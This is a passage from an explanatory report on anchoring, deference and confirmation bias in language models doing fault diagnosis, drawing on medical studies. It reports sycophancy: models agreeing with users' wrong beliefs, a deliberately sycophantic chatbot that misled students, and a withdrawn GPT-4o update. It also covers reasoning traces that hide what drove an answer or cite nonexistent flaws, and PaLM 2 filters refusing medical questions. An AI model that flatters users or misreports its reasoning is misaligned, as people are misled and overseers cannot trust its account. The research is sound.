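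Ranking whole components worked less well than ranking the connections between them, which suggests that the effect depends on routes through the model rather than on a few biased components. About two-thirds of the top connections for low anchors also ranked at the top for high anchors. But instruction training could change which connections mattered. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections identified in Qwen2.5-7B recovered 92% of the difference in that model, while the top 5% identified in its instruction-trained version recovered only 29% when tested in Qwen2.5-7B. An engineer who tried to suppress anchoring by altering these connections would have to check them again after further training.

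Adjusting too little from a starting value and merely repeating a number the model has seen would both lower m, so the method can't distinguish between them. The anchor was always one of the nine answers, so mentioning it in the prompt could have raised its score through the contextual entrainment that Niu and colleagues described.

### Why early text can have more influence

The structure of language models may favour whatever comes first in their input. According to MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025), researchers led by Xinyi Wu traced part of this preference to causal masking, a rule that lets each token draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. Early tokens can therefore influence more of the sequence than later ones can. More layers strengthen the effect, because each layer works on values that already contain information from early tokens.

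A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a ticket has only three tokens, which stand for the suspicion, the logs and the request for a diagnosis, and each token becomes the average of itself and all the tokens before it. The table shows how much each token contributes to the final token's content.

| | Suspicion | Logs | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
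| After two layers | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| After three layers | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The suspicion gains influence only because it comes first, and the logs would gain the same advantage if they came first. The effect is much weaker in real models than in this example, because real models learn which tokens to draw on and each token keeps some of its own content from one layer to the next. According to MIT News, positional encodings, which tell a model where each word is, can also counteract the effect by linking words more strongly to their neighbours. Training data can also create a preference for certain positions.

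Wu and her colleagues tested how well models find an answer in a longer text. The models did best when the answer was at the beginning and worst when it was near the middle, and improved slightly towards the end. A log entry in the middle of a long incident report may therefore have less influence than a suspected cause stated at the top. However, the experiment did not include competing explanations, so it doesn't show how models weigh one against another.

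The slot-machine experiment also differs from diagnosis because its anchors had no bearing on the questions, whereas an earlier diagnosis concerns the fault and often comes with reasons. A model may process the two through different connections. Neither line of research shows how often an early diagnosis leads a model to the wrong cause, or whether moving that diagnosis to the end of a ticket would help.

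### Medical questions with a wrong answer suggested

An older experiment came closer to diagnosis by using medical questions. In *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) took 1,273 questions from MedQA and added a sentence favouring a wrong answer. They wrote seven versions of the sentence, each representing a different bias, and called the result BiasMedQA. One version attributed the wrong answer to most of the model's colleagues, and another mentioned a recent patient with similar symptoms.

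None of the seven was labelled "anchoring". The closest was a sentence telling the model that it had previously been confident in the wrong answer, which the researchers classed as confirmation bias. This differs from real anchoring because the model had not actually reached that conclusion, and because the sentence came after the description of the patient rather than before it.

The six models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mixtral-8x7B, PaLM 2, Llama 2 70B-chat and PMC Llama 13B, a model trained on medical literature. GPT-4 was the most accurate without a suggestion, at 72.7%, and lost about five points on average when the prompt included one. Mixtral started at 51.8% and lost almost eight points, while Llama 2 lost about 20. For GPT-3.5, the paper gives an average loss of 17.8% in one place and 37.4% in another. The larger figure may be relative to GPT-3.5's original accuracy of 49.7%, since a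 loss of 17.8 points would be 36% of that.

The sentence about colleagues lowered scores the most, by an average of 24.9 points across the models. The sentence about earlier confidence lowered them by 8.1 points on average, but by only 0.2 in GPT-4, the best of these models, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. An agent's own notes may be more persuasive than a bare statement of past confidence because they usually include the reasoning behind a conclusion.

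Schmidgall and colleagues tried three debiasing prompts. The first warned the model about the specific bias, for example by telling it that the most common diagnosis isn't always correct. The second showed it an example question on which someone had wrongly followed the suggestion. The third added another example, in which the suggestion was also wrong but the answer given was correct.

The warning raised average accuracy by 3.5 to 6.5 points in every model except PMC Llama, which did not improve. With two worked examples, GPT-4 reached 75.2%, while Llama 2's accuracy fell by 4.1 points. PaLM 2 left almost all the questions with examples unanswered because its safety filters classified them as requests for medical advice.

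GPT-4 scored higher with two examples than it did without any suggestion. The examples may simply have made it better at these questions. But the suggested answer was wrong in both examples and in every test question, so a model that learned from the examples to reject the suggestion automatically would have one fewer option to consider. Because BiasMedQA contained no correct suggestions, it could not show whether the debiasing prompts would make a model ignore a correct earlier diagnosis.

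Newer models also differ from one another. In the code experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved towards the earlier verdict, as anchoring would predict, but GPT 5.2 moved away from it.

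## Deference to the person who suggests the cause

A suspected cause in a ticket often comes from the person who will read the diagnosis, whereas the label that Shahriar and colleagues attached to code came from an automated analysis. In the payments case, the engineer wrote "I think last night's database upgrade did this", and the agent's answer goes back to her. If the agent names the upgrade, it may have treated her opinion as evidence or simply agreed with her.

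Training can produce this deference, without any desire on the model's part, by making answers that agree with the user more likely, whether or not the facts support them. This matters to the team because a model that defers to the engineer will follow her more readily than it follows an equally knowledgeable colleague, while a model that treats her opinion as evidence should give both the same weight.

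*Pander Score* (2026) defines epistemic sycophancy as letting support for a claim follow the user's apparent stance "beyond any new evidence the user has supplied". The definition does not specify how much a user's opinion should itself count as evidence when the user offers nothing to support it.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement from praise, such as telling users that they are brilliant. It counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model correctly answers a neutral version of the question. In fault diagnosis, this rule excludes a model that accepted an engineer's guess because it had no diagnosis of its own. But it would still count a model that had diagnosed the fault correctly, with little confidence, and then reasonably deferred to the engineer.

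### Changing the author of a suggestion

An experiment could separate the two reasons by keeping the suspected cause fixed and changing who suggests it. For the payments case, the versions might look like this:

| Who suggests the upgrade | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| No suggestion | Only the symptoms and logs |
| Nobody in particular | "Possible cause: last night's database upgrade" |
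| A third party | "An engineer on the payments team thinks last night's database upgrade did this" |
| The user | "I'm an engineer on the payments team, and I think last night's database upgrade did this" |
| The model itself | An earlier answer, in the model's own turn, that names the upgrade |

Suppose that over many such tickets a model names the suspected cause 20% of the time with no suggestion, 24% when the suggestion has no author, 38% when it comes from a third party and 50% when it comes from the user. The user's suggestion raises the rate by 30 points. Of these, 4 come from mentioning the cause and 14 from the engineer's standing as a source. The other 12 are deference to the user, because the third party has the same job and the same opinion.

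In the version with the model's own answer, that answer adds no evidence if it came from the same logs, so the model should name the upgrade no more often than it does when the suggestion has no author. A higher rate would mean that the model favours consistency with what it has already written.

The comparison between the user and the third party works only if the prompt gives them equal knowledge. A person who reports a fault has often seen it happen, so a model could reasonably trust her more than a colleague who only heard about it. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses Syco-Bench, a set of tests that includes a similar measure of how much a model favours a user's idea over another person's.

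### Patients who suggest a diagnosis

Patients also suggest causes to their physicians. In the experiment that Martínez and Martínez criticise, Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues (2025) had physicians diagnose written cases in which the patient suggested a serious disease. The suggestion significantly influenced their diagnoses (regression coefficient 1.396, p = 0.016). If the coefficient comes from a logistic regression, the suggestion multiplied the odds by about four.

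Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues describe the effect as anchoring, while Martínez and Martínez think it may be confirmation bias. Deference is another possibility, because a physician may not want to dismiss a worried patient. An experimenter could test for deference by having the same diagnosis suggested in a colleague's referral letter instead of by the patient.

A physician also has good reasons to take such a suggestion seriously. The patient may know that a disease runs in the family. A serious disease is dangerous to miss, so it can be right to investigate even an improbable one. A higher rate of serious diagnoses after the suggestion therefore does not prove that the physicians were too agreeable.

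### Simulated patients with a fixed belief

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, had language models play the physician. GPT-4o mini played the patient in 1,273 cases from MedQA, the set of medical exam questions used in BiasMedQA. In one condition, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient believed in a wrong diagnosis throughout. This patient was supposed to include all the facts of the case, but stressed those that fitted that diagnosis and played down the rest.

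The model in the physician's role could not see the written case. It talked with the patient for three rounds, then chose one of four answers. The researchers ran every case three times with each of six models. They also tried having a different model, o1-mini, read the finished conversation and choose the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent and losses in percentage points.

| Model talking with the patient | Neutral patient | Patient with a wrong belief | Loss | Loss when o1-mini chose the answer |
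|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 | 39.0 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 25.8 | 12.5 |

When the models were wrong, they often chose the diagnosis the patient had suggested. The share of errors that matched it ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zuo and colleagues compare these figures with 33.3%, the share expected if a model picked at random among the three wrong answers.

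That baseline is too low, because the researchers had the patient suggest the wrong answer that GPT-4o mini rated most plausible. A model might often choose that answer without the suggestion. We can't calculate a better baseline, because the study recorded only whether answers to the neutral patient were right or wrong. But GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the patient's diagnosis in about 61% of all cases and made errors of any kind in only 36% with the neutral patient, so the biased patient must have added at least 25 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the patient's diagnosis in only 16% of cases and made errors in 27% with the neutral patient. It might have made all of those matching errors without the suggestion, although its accuracy still fell by 7 points with the biased patient.

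The simulation doesn't separate deference from the use of evidence. The biased patient stated a belief, repeated it and gave a slanted account of the symptoms, and any of these could have lowered accuracy. When o1-mini diagnosed from conversations that other models had conducted, it had no patient to agree with, but its accuracy still fell by between 5.5 and 14.8 points when the patient was biased. When it conducted the whole consultation itself, its accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, from 87.2% to 85.1%. Some of the loss therefore seems to come from the conversations that the other models produced. Zuo and colleagues suggest that weaker models reinforce the patient's story while they take the history.

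They recommend this division of work and report that for most models it recovered about 90% to 140% of the accuracy lost to bias. But o1-mini was better at these questions, and it raised accuracy with neutral patients too. The losses in the last column are a fairer measure of how well the arrangement resists bias. They were smaller for five of the six models and larger for GPT-4o.

Instructions helped less. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy with the biased patient by 2.5 to 5.5 points in all six models, but telling them to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions before deciding lowered it in four.

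All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and Zuo and colleagues describe their patient as unusually stubborn, so the losses are a poor guide to how a current model would respond to an ordinary patient. Some newer models are harder to mislead, at least by professionals, as Lopez and colleagues found with Gemini 3 Pro.

### The same false answer from different sources

Shapira and colleagues came closer to the experiment that varies who makes the suggestion, although they used general-knowledge questions, not diagnoses. They gave the same GPT-5.6 and Claude models a tempting wrong answer and varied the source that supported it. In some versions, the user wrote "I believe the answer is B" or reported that a friend thought so. In others, the answer came from a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool. They also varied a source's stated accuracy.

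The models followed credible outside sources far more often than they followed the user. We would expect this if they treat a suggestion as evidence, since a textbook is usually more reliable than a stranger's belief. In another test, a professor and the user each supported a different wrong answer in the same prompt. When the models changed their answer, they chose the professor's more often than the user's.

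The user still had more influence than the friend, although neither had any credentials. The extra switches may be deference to the user, but the two sentences also differ in what they imply. Someone who writes "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was B" hasn't endorsed the answer and may doubt it, so a model could reasonably give that sentence less weight. The experiment also had no version in which the suggestion came from the model itself or from nobody, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from merely mentioning an answer.

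Most of the models followed a wrong answer nearly as often when the user said a lookup tool had returned it as when the tool actually returned it. An engineer who writes in an incident ticket that the monitoring tool traced the fault to the upgrade may therefore influence the diagnosis almost as much as the tool's own output would, even if she has misread it.

Shapira and colleagues then kept the user's false belief in the prompt and changed who would see the answer. They told the models either that the user would see it and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both conditions, they told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness. The models followed the user's belief about equally often in both conditions. If they had agreed in order to please the user, they should have agreed less often when the user couldn't see the answer.

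To check whether the models had ignored the information about the audience, the researchers asked them who would receive the answer. They also had the models choose between RELAY, which earned points only if the user received the response, and SAFE, which earned a fixed number of points either way. In some versions, the better choice depended on the audience. These checks confirmed that the models could use the information.

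This is good evidence against a strategy of telling users what they want to hear only while they are watching, but weaker evidence against deference in general, because a habit of agreeing instilled by training could operate whether or not anyone is watching. The prompts also included a statement that approval didn't count towards the score. Ordinary users don't say this, and it may have weakened any tendency to seek approval.

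### How ratings can reward agreement

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model or preference model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, this process teaches the language model to agree.

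We can work out when that would happen. Suppose that one answer is wrong but agrees with the user, while the other is right but disagrees. Let q be the share of raters who know the right answer and choose it. Let a be the share of the other raters who choose the answer that agrees. Then:

share of comparisons won by the wrong answer = (1 − q) · a

If 30% of raters know the right answer and 80% of the rest prefer a wrong answer that agrees with the user, raters will choose the wrong answer in 56% of comparisons, and training on those comparisons will favour it. The problem is likely to be worse in fault diagnosis than in general knowledge, because nobody yet knows the cause when the model answers, so an engineer who rates the diagnosis on the spot can only judge whether it seems right.

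As Shapira and colleagues summarise it, Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that both people and preference models gave higher ratings to answers that affirmed the user. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a widely used model, because the update was excessively sycophantic. OpenAI explained that a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025, *Invisible Saboteurs*).

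Shapira and colleagues don't dispute that preference training rewards agreement, but they differ on what the model learns. They argue that models have a general ability to revise answers in light of new information, and that sycophancy arises when the user's word has too much influence on those revisions. To test this, they searched two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that support deference to users.

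They collected 512 examples for each model in which it had given way to a user. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the loss ℓ, a number that is higher when the model is less likely to produce a given response:

estimated change in loss = −w · ∂ℓ/∂w

A large positive value means that removing the weight should make the sycophantic response less likely. The researchers excluded weights that also seemed important for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the top 1,000 of the rest to zero, or roughly one weight in ten million.

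The models then deferred to users less often, including on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, while their scores on general tests barely changed. But they also responded less to experts, reference works and tools, even when these sources gave the correct answer to a question the model had got wrong. The weights had been chosen without any examples of outside sources, so the result suggests that deference to users and deference to outside sources partly share a mechanism.

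Deference to users and updating on reliable sources share only some of the same weights. When the researchers repeated the search with reliable sources in place of users, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with different examples of deference to users. Some weights may therefore respond specifically to the user, and some of the deference may go beyond ordinary updating.

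Shapira and colleagues also tried system prompts that warned models against deferring to the user but didn't mention other sources. With these prompts, the models followed both users and reliable sources less often. A diagnosis agent given such an instruction to reduce sycophancy might resist the engineer's guess about the upgrade but also undervalue a correct finding from the database team.

### Novices with an agreeable assistant

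When a model agrees with a person's wrong suspicion about a fault, that person may spend time investigating the wrong cause. Bo and colleagues studied this with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had to improve two small prediction programs in which the researchers had planted four faults each. One program, for example, was trained on data with ten times as many examples of one class as of the other.

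The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to work on the program with a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Each student used one chatbot for the first program and another for the second. A hidden model compared every question with the known faults to identify misconceptions the student seemed to hold, and passed them to the chatbot. One chatbot also had instructions to be sycophantic and tended to endorse these misconceptions, while the other tended to correct them.

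The researchers scored each repaired program by its F1 score, which combines the share of true cases the program finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. With the corrective chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the improvement possible from fixing every fault. With the sycophantic one, they achieved 5%, which was not significantly different from zero. Students asked both chatbots about misconceptions at similar rates and relied on both to a similar degree, so the difference came mainly from the chatbots' answers.

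One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a fault that wasn't there. The chatbot agreed and supplied irrelevant code, which the student spent several turns trying to make run. Correction didn't always help either. Another student was sure that a program could not be overfitting (learning accidental details of its training data) because it used only six features. The corrective chatbot rightly identified overfitting as the problem, but the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable.

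The researchers made the chatbot sycophantic on purpose, so the experiment measures the harm an agreeable assistant can do, but not how agreeable assistants usually are. The gap between the sycophantic and corrective chatbots may also be larger than it would be in practice, because the corrective one had hints derived from the list of faults, while a real diagnosis agent doesn't know in advance which of the engineer's beliefs are wrong. The experiment had no group working without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the sycophantic one was worse than no help.

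Most of the students didn't notice the sycophancy. Only seven of the 24 described a difference related to it when the researchers asked them to compare the chatbots, and some blamed their own questions for the results. The students rated the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives, but their ratings of helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly between the chatbots. Ratings like these would give a developer little reason to train a model to correct users, even though correction produced much better repairs.

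### Signs of influence in the written reasoning

If a diagnosis agent can follow an engineer's suggestion and then justify its answer on other grounds, its reasoning trace does not reliably show whether her suspicion influenced the diagnosis. Turpin and colleagues raised this problem in a 2023 paper on unfaithful explanations, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and Shapira and colleagues based some of their prompts on its design.

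The experiments by Shapira and colleagues and by Zuo and colleagues can't settle this question for current or older models, because both asked for a single letter as the final answer. The code experiment by Shahriar and colleagues is a reason for caution, because GPT 5.2 sometimes reached a verdict that depended on the author's title and justified it with a nonexistent flaw.

A paired test can measure disclosure directly. The experimenter runs each ticket with and without the suspicion, and selects those in which the diagnosis changes to the suspected cause. The next step is to read the traces of the selected runs and calculate:

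disclosure rate = traces that credit the suspicion ÷ diagnoses that changed to the suspected cause

A trace can mention the engineer's suspicion without giving it as a reason for the diagnosis, as in "The engineer suspects the upgrade, so I will check the database first." An example that does give it as a reason is "The upgrade is the most likely cause because the engineer who runs this service suspects it." A trace that cites only two slow queries counts as not mentioning the suspicion, even if the model ignored the same queries when the ticket contained no suspicion. The experimenter should also run the version without the suspicion several times, because some diagnoses change between identical runs, and in those cases the suspicion may have had no influence to report.

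An incident team can make the same comparison on a single ticket by rerunning it in a fresh conversation that leaves out the engineer's suspicion. If the diagnosis is consistently different over several such runs, the suspicion probably influenced the original, whatever the trace contains. A trace that credits the engineer's opinion is still useful, because she then knows that the diagnosis already includes her guess and that she should not count the guess again.

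## Looking for and reading evidence in favour of a hypothesis

An engineer's suspicion can change which evidence an agent collects as well as what it concludes. Confirmation bias means seeking, interpreting or weighing evidence in a way that favours a hypothesis already held. In the payments case, an agent that suspects the upgrade might query only the database (biased search). It might take log entries about requests waiting for a connection as proof that the database is slow, although a leak would produce the same entries (biased interpretation). Or it might read every entry correctly but treat two slow queries as strong evidence that the upgrade is at fault and dismiss thousands of fast ones as a monitoring error (biased weighting).

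In terms of Bayes' rule, biased search affects which evidence enters the calculation, biased interpretation affects what the agent thinks the evidence is, and biased weighting distorts the likelihoods. An agent with a biased search can reason well about everything it has found and still name the wrong cause, because it never collected the evidence of the actual fault.

### The 2-4-6 task

In 1960, in the classic experiment on biased search, the psychologist Peter Wason asked 29 people to discover a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Wason told the participants that 2-4-6 obeyed the rule. For each new sequence they proposed, they wrote down their reason and learned whether the sequence obeyed the rule. They could announce a rule at any time and continue if it was wrong.

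The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. People tend to think of something narrower, such as even numbers increasing by two, and propose sequences like 8-10-12. The answer is always yes, but that doesn't show which of the two rules is correct. Only six participants were right the first time they announced a rule, although 21 eventually found it. Those six had proposed an average of 1.79 sequences that contradicted their own hypothesis for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

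### When a confirming test is a good test

Psychologists traditionally considered this behaviour irrational. In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha replied that positive testing, which means testing cases expected to fit a hypothesis, can also prove the hypothesis wrong. Whether it can do so depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule, as Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) explain in *FALSIFYBENCH*. The table gives three possibilities, all consistent with 2-4-6.

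| Hypothesis | True rule | A test that fits the hypothesis | A test that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers increasing by two | Any increasing numbers | 8-10-12 gets "yes", which teaches nothing | 1-2-3 gets "yes", so the hypothesis is wrong |
| Any increasing numbers | Even numbers increasing by two | 1-2-3 gets "no", so the hypothesis is wrong | 6-4-2 gets "no", which teaches nothing |
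| Any even numbers | Any increasing numbers | 6-4-2 gets "no", so the hypothesis is wrong | 1-2-3 gets "yes", so the hypothesis is wrong |

Positive testing can reveal that a hypothesis is too broad, but it fails when the hypothesis is too narrow, as in Wason's task, because every sequence that fits the hypothesis then also fits the true rule.

Both situations arise in fault diagnosis. Suppose the team believes that only card payments are timing out, when in fact every request that needs a connection is. Checking more card payments will keep supporting this belief, but checking a refund would refute it. Suppose instead that the team believes the upgrade slowed the database for every service that uses it. The natural positive test is to check another of those services, which should also be slow. If it runs normally, the belief is wrong.

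An agent that checks the database first because it suspects a fault there is therefore not necessarily biased. Its search is poor if it runs only tests that would give the same result whether or not the upgrade caused the fault, such as checking whether the connection pool is full.

### Rule-discovery games for language models

Jhaveri and colleagues had language models play a version of Wason's game. Each of the 80 games began with a sequence that satisfied four plausible rules, including the hidden one. For example, −9, 55, −71 contains only odd numbers, has its largest number in the middle, mixes positive and negative numbers, and includes a multiple of three. On each of up to 45 turns, the model stated its current guess at the rule and then proposed a sequence to test.

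The researchers reported the ratio of tests that contradicted the model's guess to tests that fitted it. The table converts this ratio into the percentage of tests that contradicted the guess. "Thinking" means the model wrote out reasoning before it answered. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B date from 2024.

| Model | Tests that contradicted its guess (%) | Games in which it found the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
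| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 40 | 73 |
| QwQ-32B (thinking) | 26 | 50 |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking) | 12 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (thinking) | 24 | 35 |
| Qwen3-14B (thinking) | 16 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 | 33 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42 | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking) | 13 | 21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26 | 6 |

Every model mostly ran tests that fitted its guess about the rule. Among both thinking and non-thinking models, those that ran more tests contradicting their guess tended to find more rules. But the three Qwen3 models found more rules with thinking switched on, even though the share of contradicting tests fell by about half or more. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the improvement from thinking did not come from reduced confirmation bias.

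The share of contradictory tests is also an imperfect measure of biased search, because guesses in these games weren't always narrower than the rule. If a model guesses "mixed signs" and the rule is "all odd", the sequence −2, 4, 6 fits the guess but gets a "no", which refutes the guess. Under the measure in the table, this useful test would count towards confirmation bias.

Bertolazzi and colleagues avoided most of this problem by designing games in which the first guess would usually be too narrow. They gave 12 models three words for vertebrates, such as a bat, a bird and a tarsier, when the hidden rule was "animals". A model that guessed "vertebrates" and proposed more vertebrates would always be told that they fit the rule, whereas proposing three insects would reveal that the rule was broader. The models had 20 turns to find the rule.

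GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75 of 100 games, the best result, and tried to contradict its own hypothesis in 73% of its tests. GPT-OSS-120B found 68 rules. DeepSeek-V3.1 found 41, the most of any model that did not reason before answering. The models that did not reason tried to contradict their hypotheses in only 18% to 34% of tests. Reasoning alone was not enough, since GPT-5-Nano, a small reasoning model, found just 12 rules. In the researchers' regression, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of confirming tests lowered the odds of success by about a third.

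By design, a model could refute a narrow guess in these games only with tests meant to contradict it, so the experiment can't show that an agent should always prefer such tests. It does show that many models kept running uninformative tests when better ones were available. Poor hypotheses were also a problem. In 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it considered at least one rule about spelling, such as words that start with the same letter. Lost games ran for all 20 turns, which left more time for strange guesses, but poor hypotheses would also be a problem in diagnosis. An agent that never thinks of a connection leak is unlikely to test for one, however hard it tries to refute the idea that the upgrade caused the fault.

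Neither experiment involved real faults, and Jhaveri and colleagues list debugging among the tasks that still need testing. They also found that prompting the thinking models for contrary evidence helped them find more rules.

### How a suspected diagnosis changes what physicians see

The answers in these games were a plain yes or no, which left little room for biased interpretation, but medical evidence leaves much more. *The Influence of a Tentative Diagnosis on the Identification of Features* (LeBlanc, 2000) criticised the common assumption that physicians evaluate a patient's signs largely independently of the diagnosis they have in mind. *Believing is seeing* (Leblanc, Brooks and Norman, 2002) later examined how a hypothesis affects the interpretation of clinical features.

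An earlier paper, *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology* (Norman, Brooks and colleagues, 1992), tested that assumption on radiologists. The researchers gave experts and novices films with clinical histories that suggested either bronchiolitis, an inflammation of the small airways, or a healthy patient. For the difficult films, they invented the histories and varied which kind of history accompanied each film. The history affected both the radiologists' diagnoses and their ratings of which features were present on the film.

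A radiologist can reasonably use the patient's history to interpret a faint shadow, since the shadow is more likely to be real if the patient has bronchiolitis. But a radiologist who then cites the shadow as independent support for bronchiolitis has counted the history twice.

This kind of bias can also arise when image quality is good. In *Producing Biased Diagnoses With Unambiguous Stimuli*, Hannah and Brooks (2006) imitated medical diagnosis with invented categories. Before classifying each item, participants rated how likely it was to belong to a suggested category, which was either the right one or a plausible alternative. Rating the suggestion first biased their classifications substantially towards it, even though the items were clear, the rules were explicit and participants were not rushed.

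*Assessment of Diagnostic Skills in Specialist Examinations Should Include Lessons Learnt From Misdiagnosis* describes a similar problem in trainee physicians. In 35 encounters that included misleading background information, the trainees identified the key findings in only eight. When the examiners then asked a direct question without that information, the trainees identified the findings in 29. The direct question always came second and may have pointed them to the findings, so the difference is probably larger than the effect of the misleading background alone.

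A misreading can also come from inexperience. In *Context and clinical reasoning*, McBee, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2018) asked 17 medical students to think aloud while watching recorded consultations. One student mistook Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer that can be a sign of HIV, for a bruise. The student may have been fitting the mark to another diagnosis or may not have recognised it. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show which happened.

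### Weighing new findings to support an early diagnosis

Physicians can agree on what a finding is but disagree about its importance. Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009), in *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, gave 84 family physicians a case that could have been either a heart problem or a muscular one. The physicians who favoured a pulled muscle played down important cues that the others saw as evidence of a heart problem. Most felt fairly or very certain of their diagnosis despite the conflicting evidence. The physicians' diagnoses may have affected how they weighed the cues, or it may have been the other way round.

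Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012) later addressed this in *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*. They gave 102 physicians three cases, each of which opened with information favouring one of two competing diagnoses. The researchers called this information the "steer". The physicians then rated how strongly each new item supported one diagnosis over the other. Information distortion means rating an item as more favourable to the leading diagnosis than it really is.

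Of the physicians who initially leaned towards the diagnosis the steer suggested, 56% stayed with it after reading conflicting information. This figure alone doesn't prove bias, because the steer was genuine evidence and might still have outweighed what followed. The ratings are better evidence of bias, because physicians who distorted the new information more were also more likely to stay with the first diagnosis (odds ratio 1.4, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.79). Kostopoulou and colleagues found that distortion seemed to decline after ten years in family medicine. It was also small compared with the distortion measured in other groups.

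The physicians received their information in a fixed order and could not ask for more, so the study measured biased reading but not biased search. It also used a single rating of one diagnosis against the other, which can't show whether a physician exaggerated support for the favourite or played down support for its rival. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016) discuss this limitation in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*.

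### Separating anchoring from confirmation bias

A physician who stays with an early diagnosis may have anchored on it, or may have looked for and interpreted later evidence selectively. Martínez and Martínez argue that studies using written cases often confuse the two because they record only the final diagnosis. These biases may need different remedies. Offering another starting point might reduce anchoring, for example, but may not help a physician who orders only the tests that could support a favourite diagnosis.

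They propose an experiment that varies two things. One is whether the physician receives a neutral cue, such as the number of patients seen that day, or a cue that suggests a disease. The other is whether the physician lists possible diagnoses before or after receiving the cue. This gives four conditions, and a control group receives no cue. Martínez and Martínez have not run the experiment, but a team could easily adapt it for a language model:

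| Cue | Causes listed before the cue | Causes listed after the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Symptoms, list of causes, "this is the 47th ticket today", diagnosis | Symptoms, "this is the 47th ticket today", list of causes, diagnosis |
| Suspected cause | Symptoms, list of causes, "I think the upgrade did this", diagnosis | Symptoms, "I think the upgrade did this", list of causes, diagnosis |

According to Martínez and Martínez, comparing the two neutral conditions would isolate anchoring. Comparing the other two would show whether a suggestion works differently on someone who already has a hypothesis. A ticket number doesn't favour any cause, but the number 47 might influence a numerical estimate, so the experimenter should ask for the percentage probability that the upgrade is responsible. The control should also have two versions, with and without a list of causes, because writing the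 list could itself change the diagnosis.

The final answers would still not distinguish between the two biases, so Martínez and Martínez also recommend recording how physicians reach a diagnosis. If physicians mostly request tests that could support the suggested disease and neglect those that could rule out alternatives, confirmation bias is the better explanation. The order of their requests, the time they take and what they say when thinking aloud can provide further evidence.

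The first of these measures is easy to collect for an agent, because its log of tool calls records every request in order. The agent's reasoning trace resembles thinking aloud, but may omit what influenced the answer. Response time is harder to apply to models, because a model can take longer just by writing more.

Experimenters can also control the evidence a model sees in a way that would be difficult with physicians. They can let the agent choose its own queries in one condition and give it a fixed set of logs in another. If the engineer's suspicion changes the diagnosis only when the agent chooses its queries, the problem is in the search. If the suspicion also changes the diagnosis from fixed logs, experimenters can ask the model to rate how strongly each entry favours the upgrade over the leak, as Kostopoulou and colleagues did with physicians. Ratings that shift towards the upgrade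 when the prompt includes the suspicion would suggest that the model is misreading the evidence or weighting it in a biased way. If the diagnosis changes but the ratings don't, the model may be anchoring, deferring to the engineer or giving her opinion the weight it deserves.

### Tests that medical agents did not request

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) studied how models search for information in a more realistic setting. They tested 32 models on 20 invented cases, most of them complex blood cancers. Each case had three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to the final choice of treatment. At every turn, the model could request one piece of information or commit to a diagnosis and treatment plan.

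| Round | Examples of what models could request | Average requests | Available items obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient visit | Blood counts, clotting tests, bedside imaging | 7.5 | 56.8% |
| Hospital ward | Biopsies, tests to identify cell types, focused imaging | 4.2 | 56.7% |
| Final assessment | Genetic and chromosome tests, tests for remaining disease | 1.8 | 25.7% |

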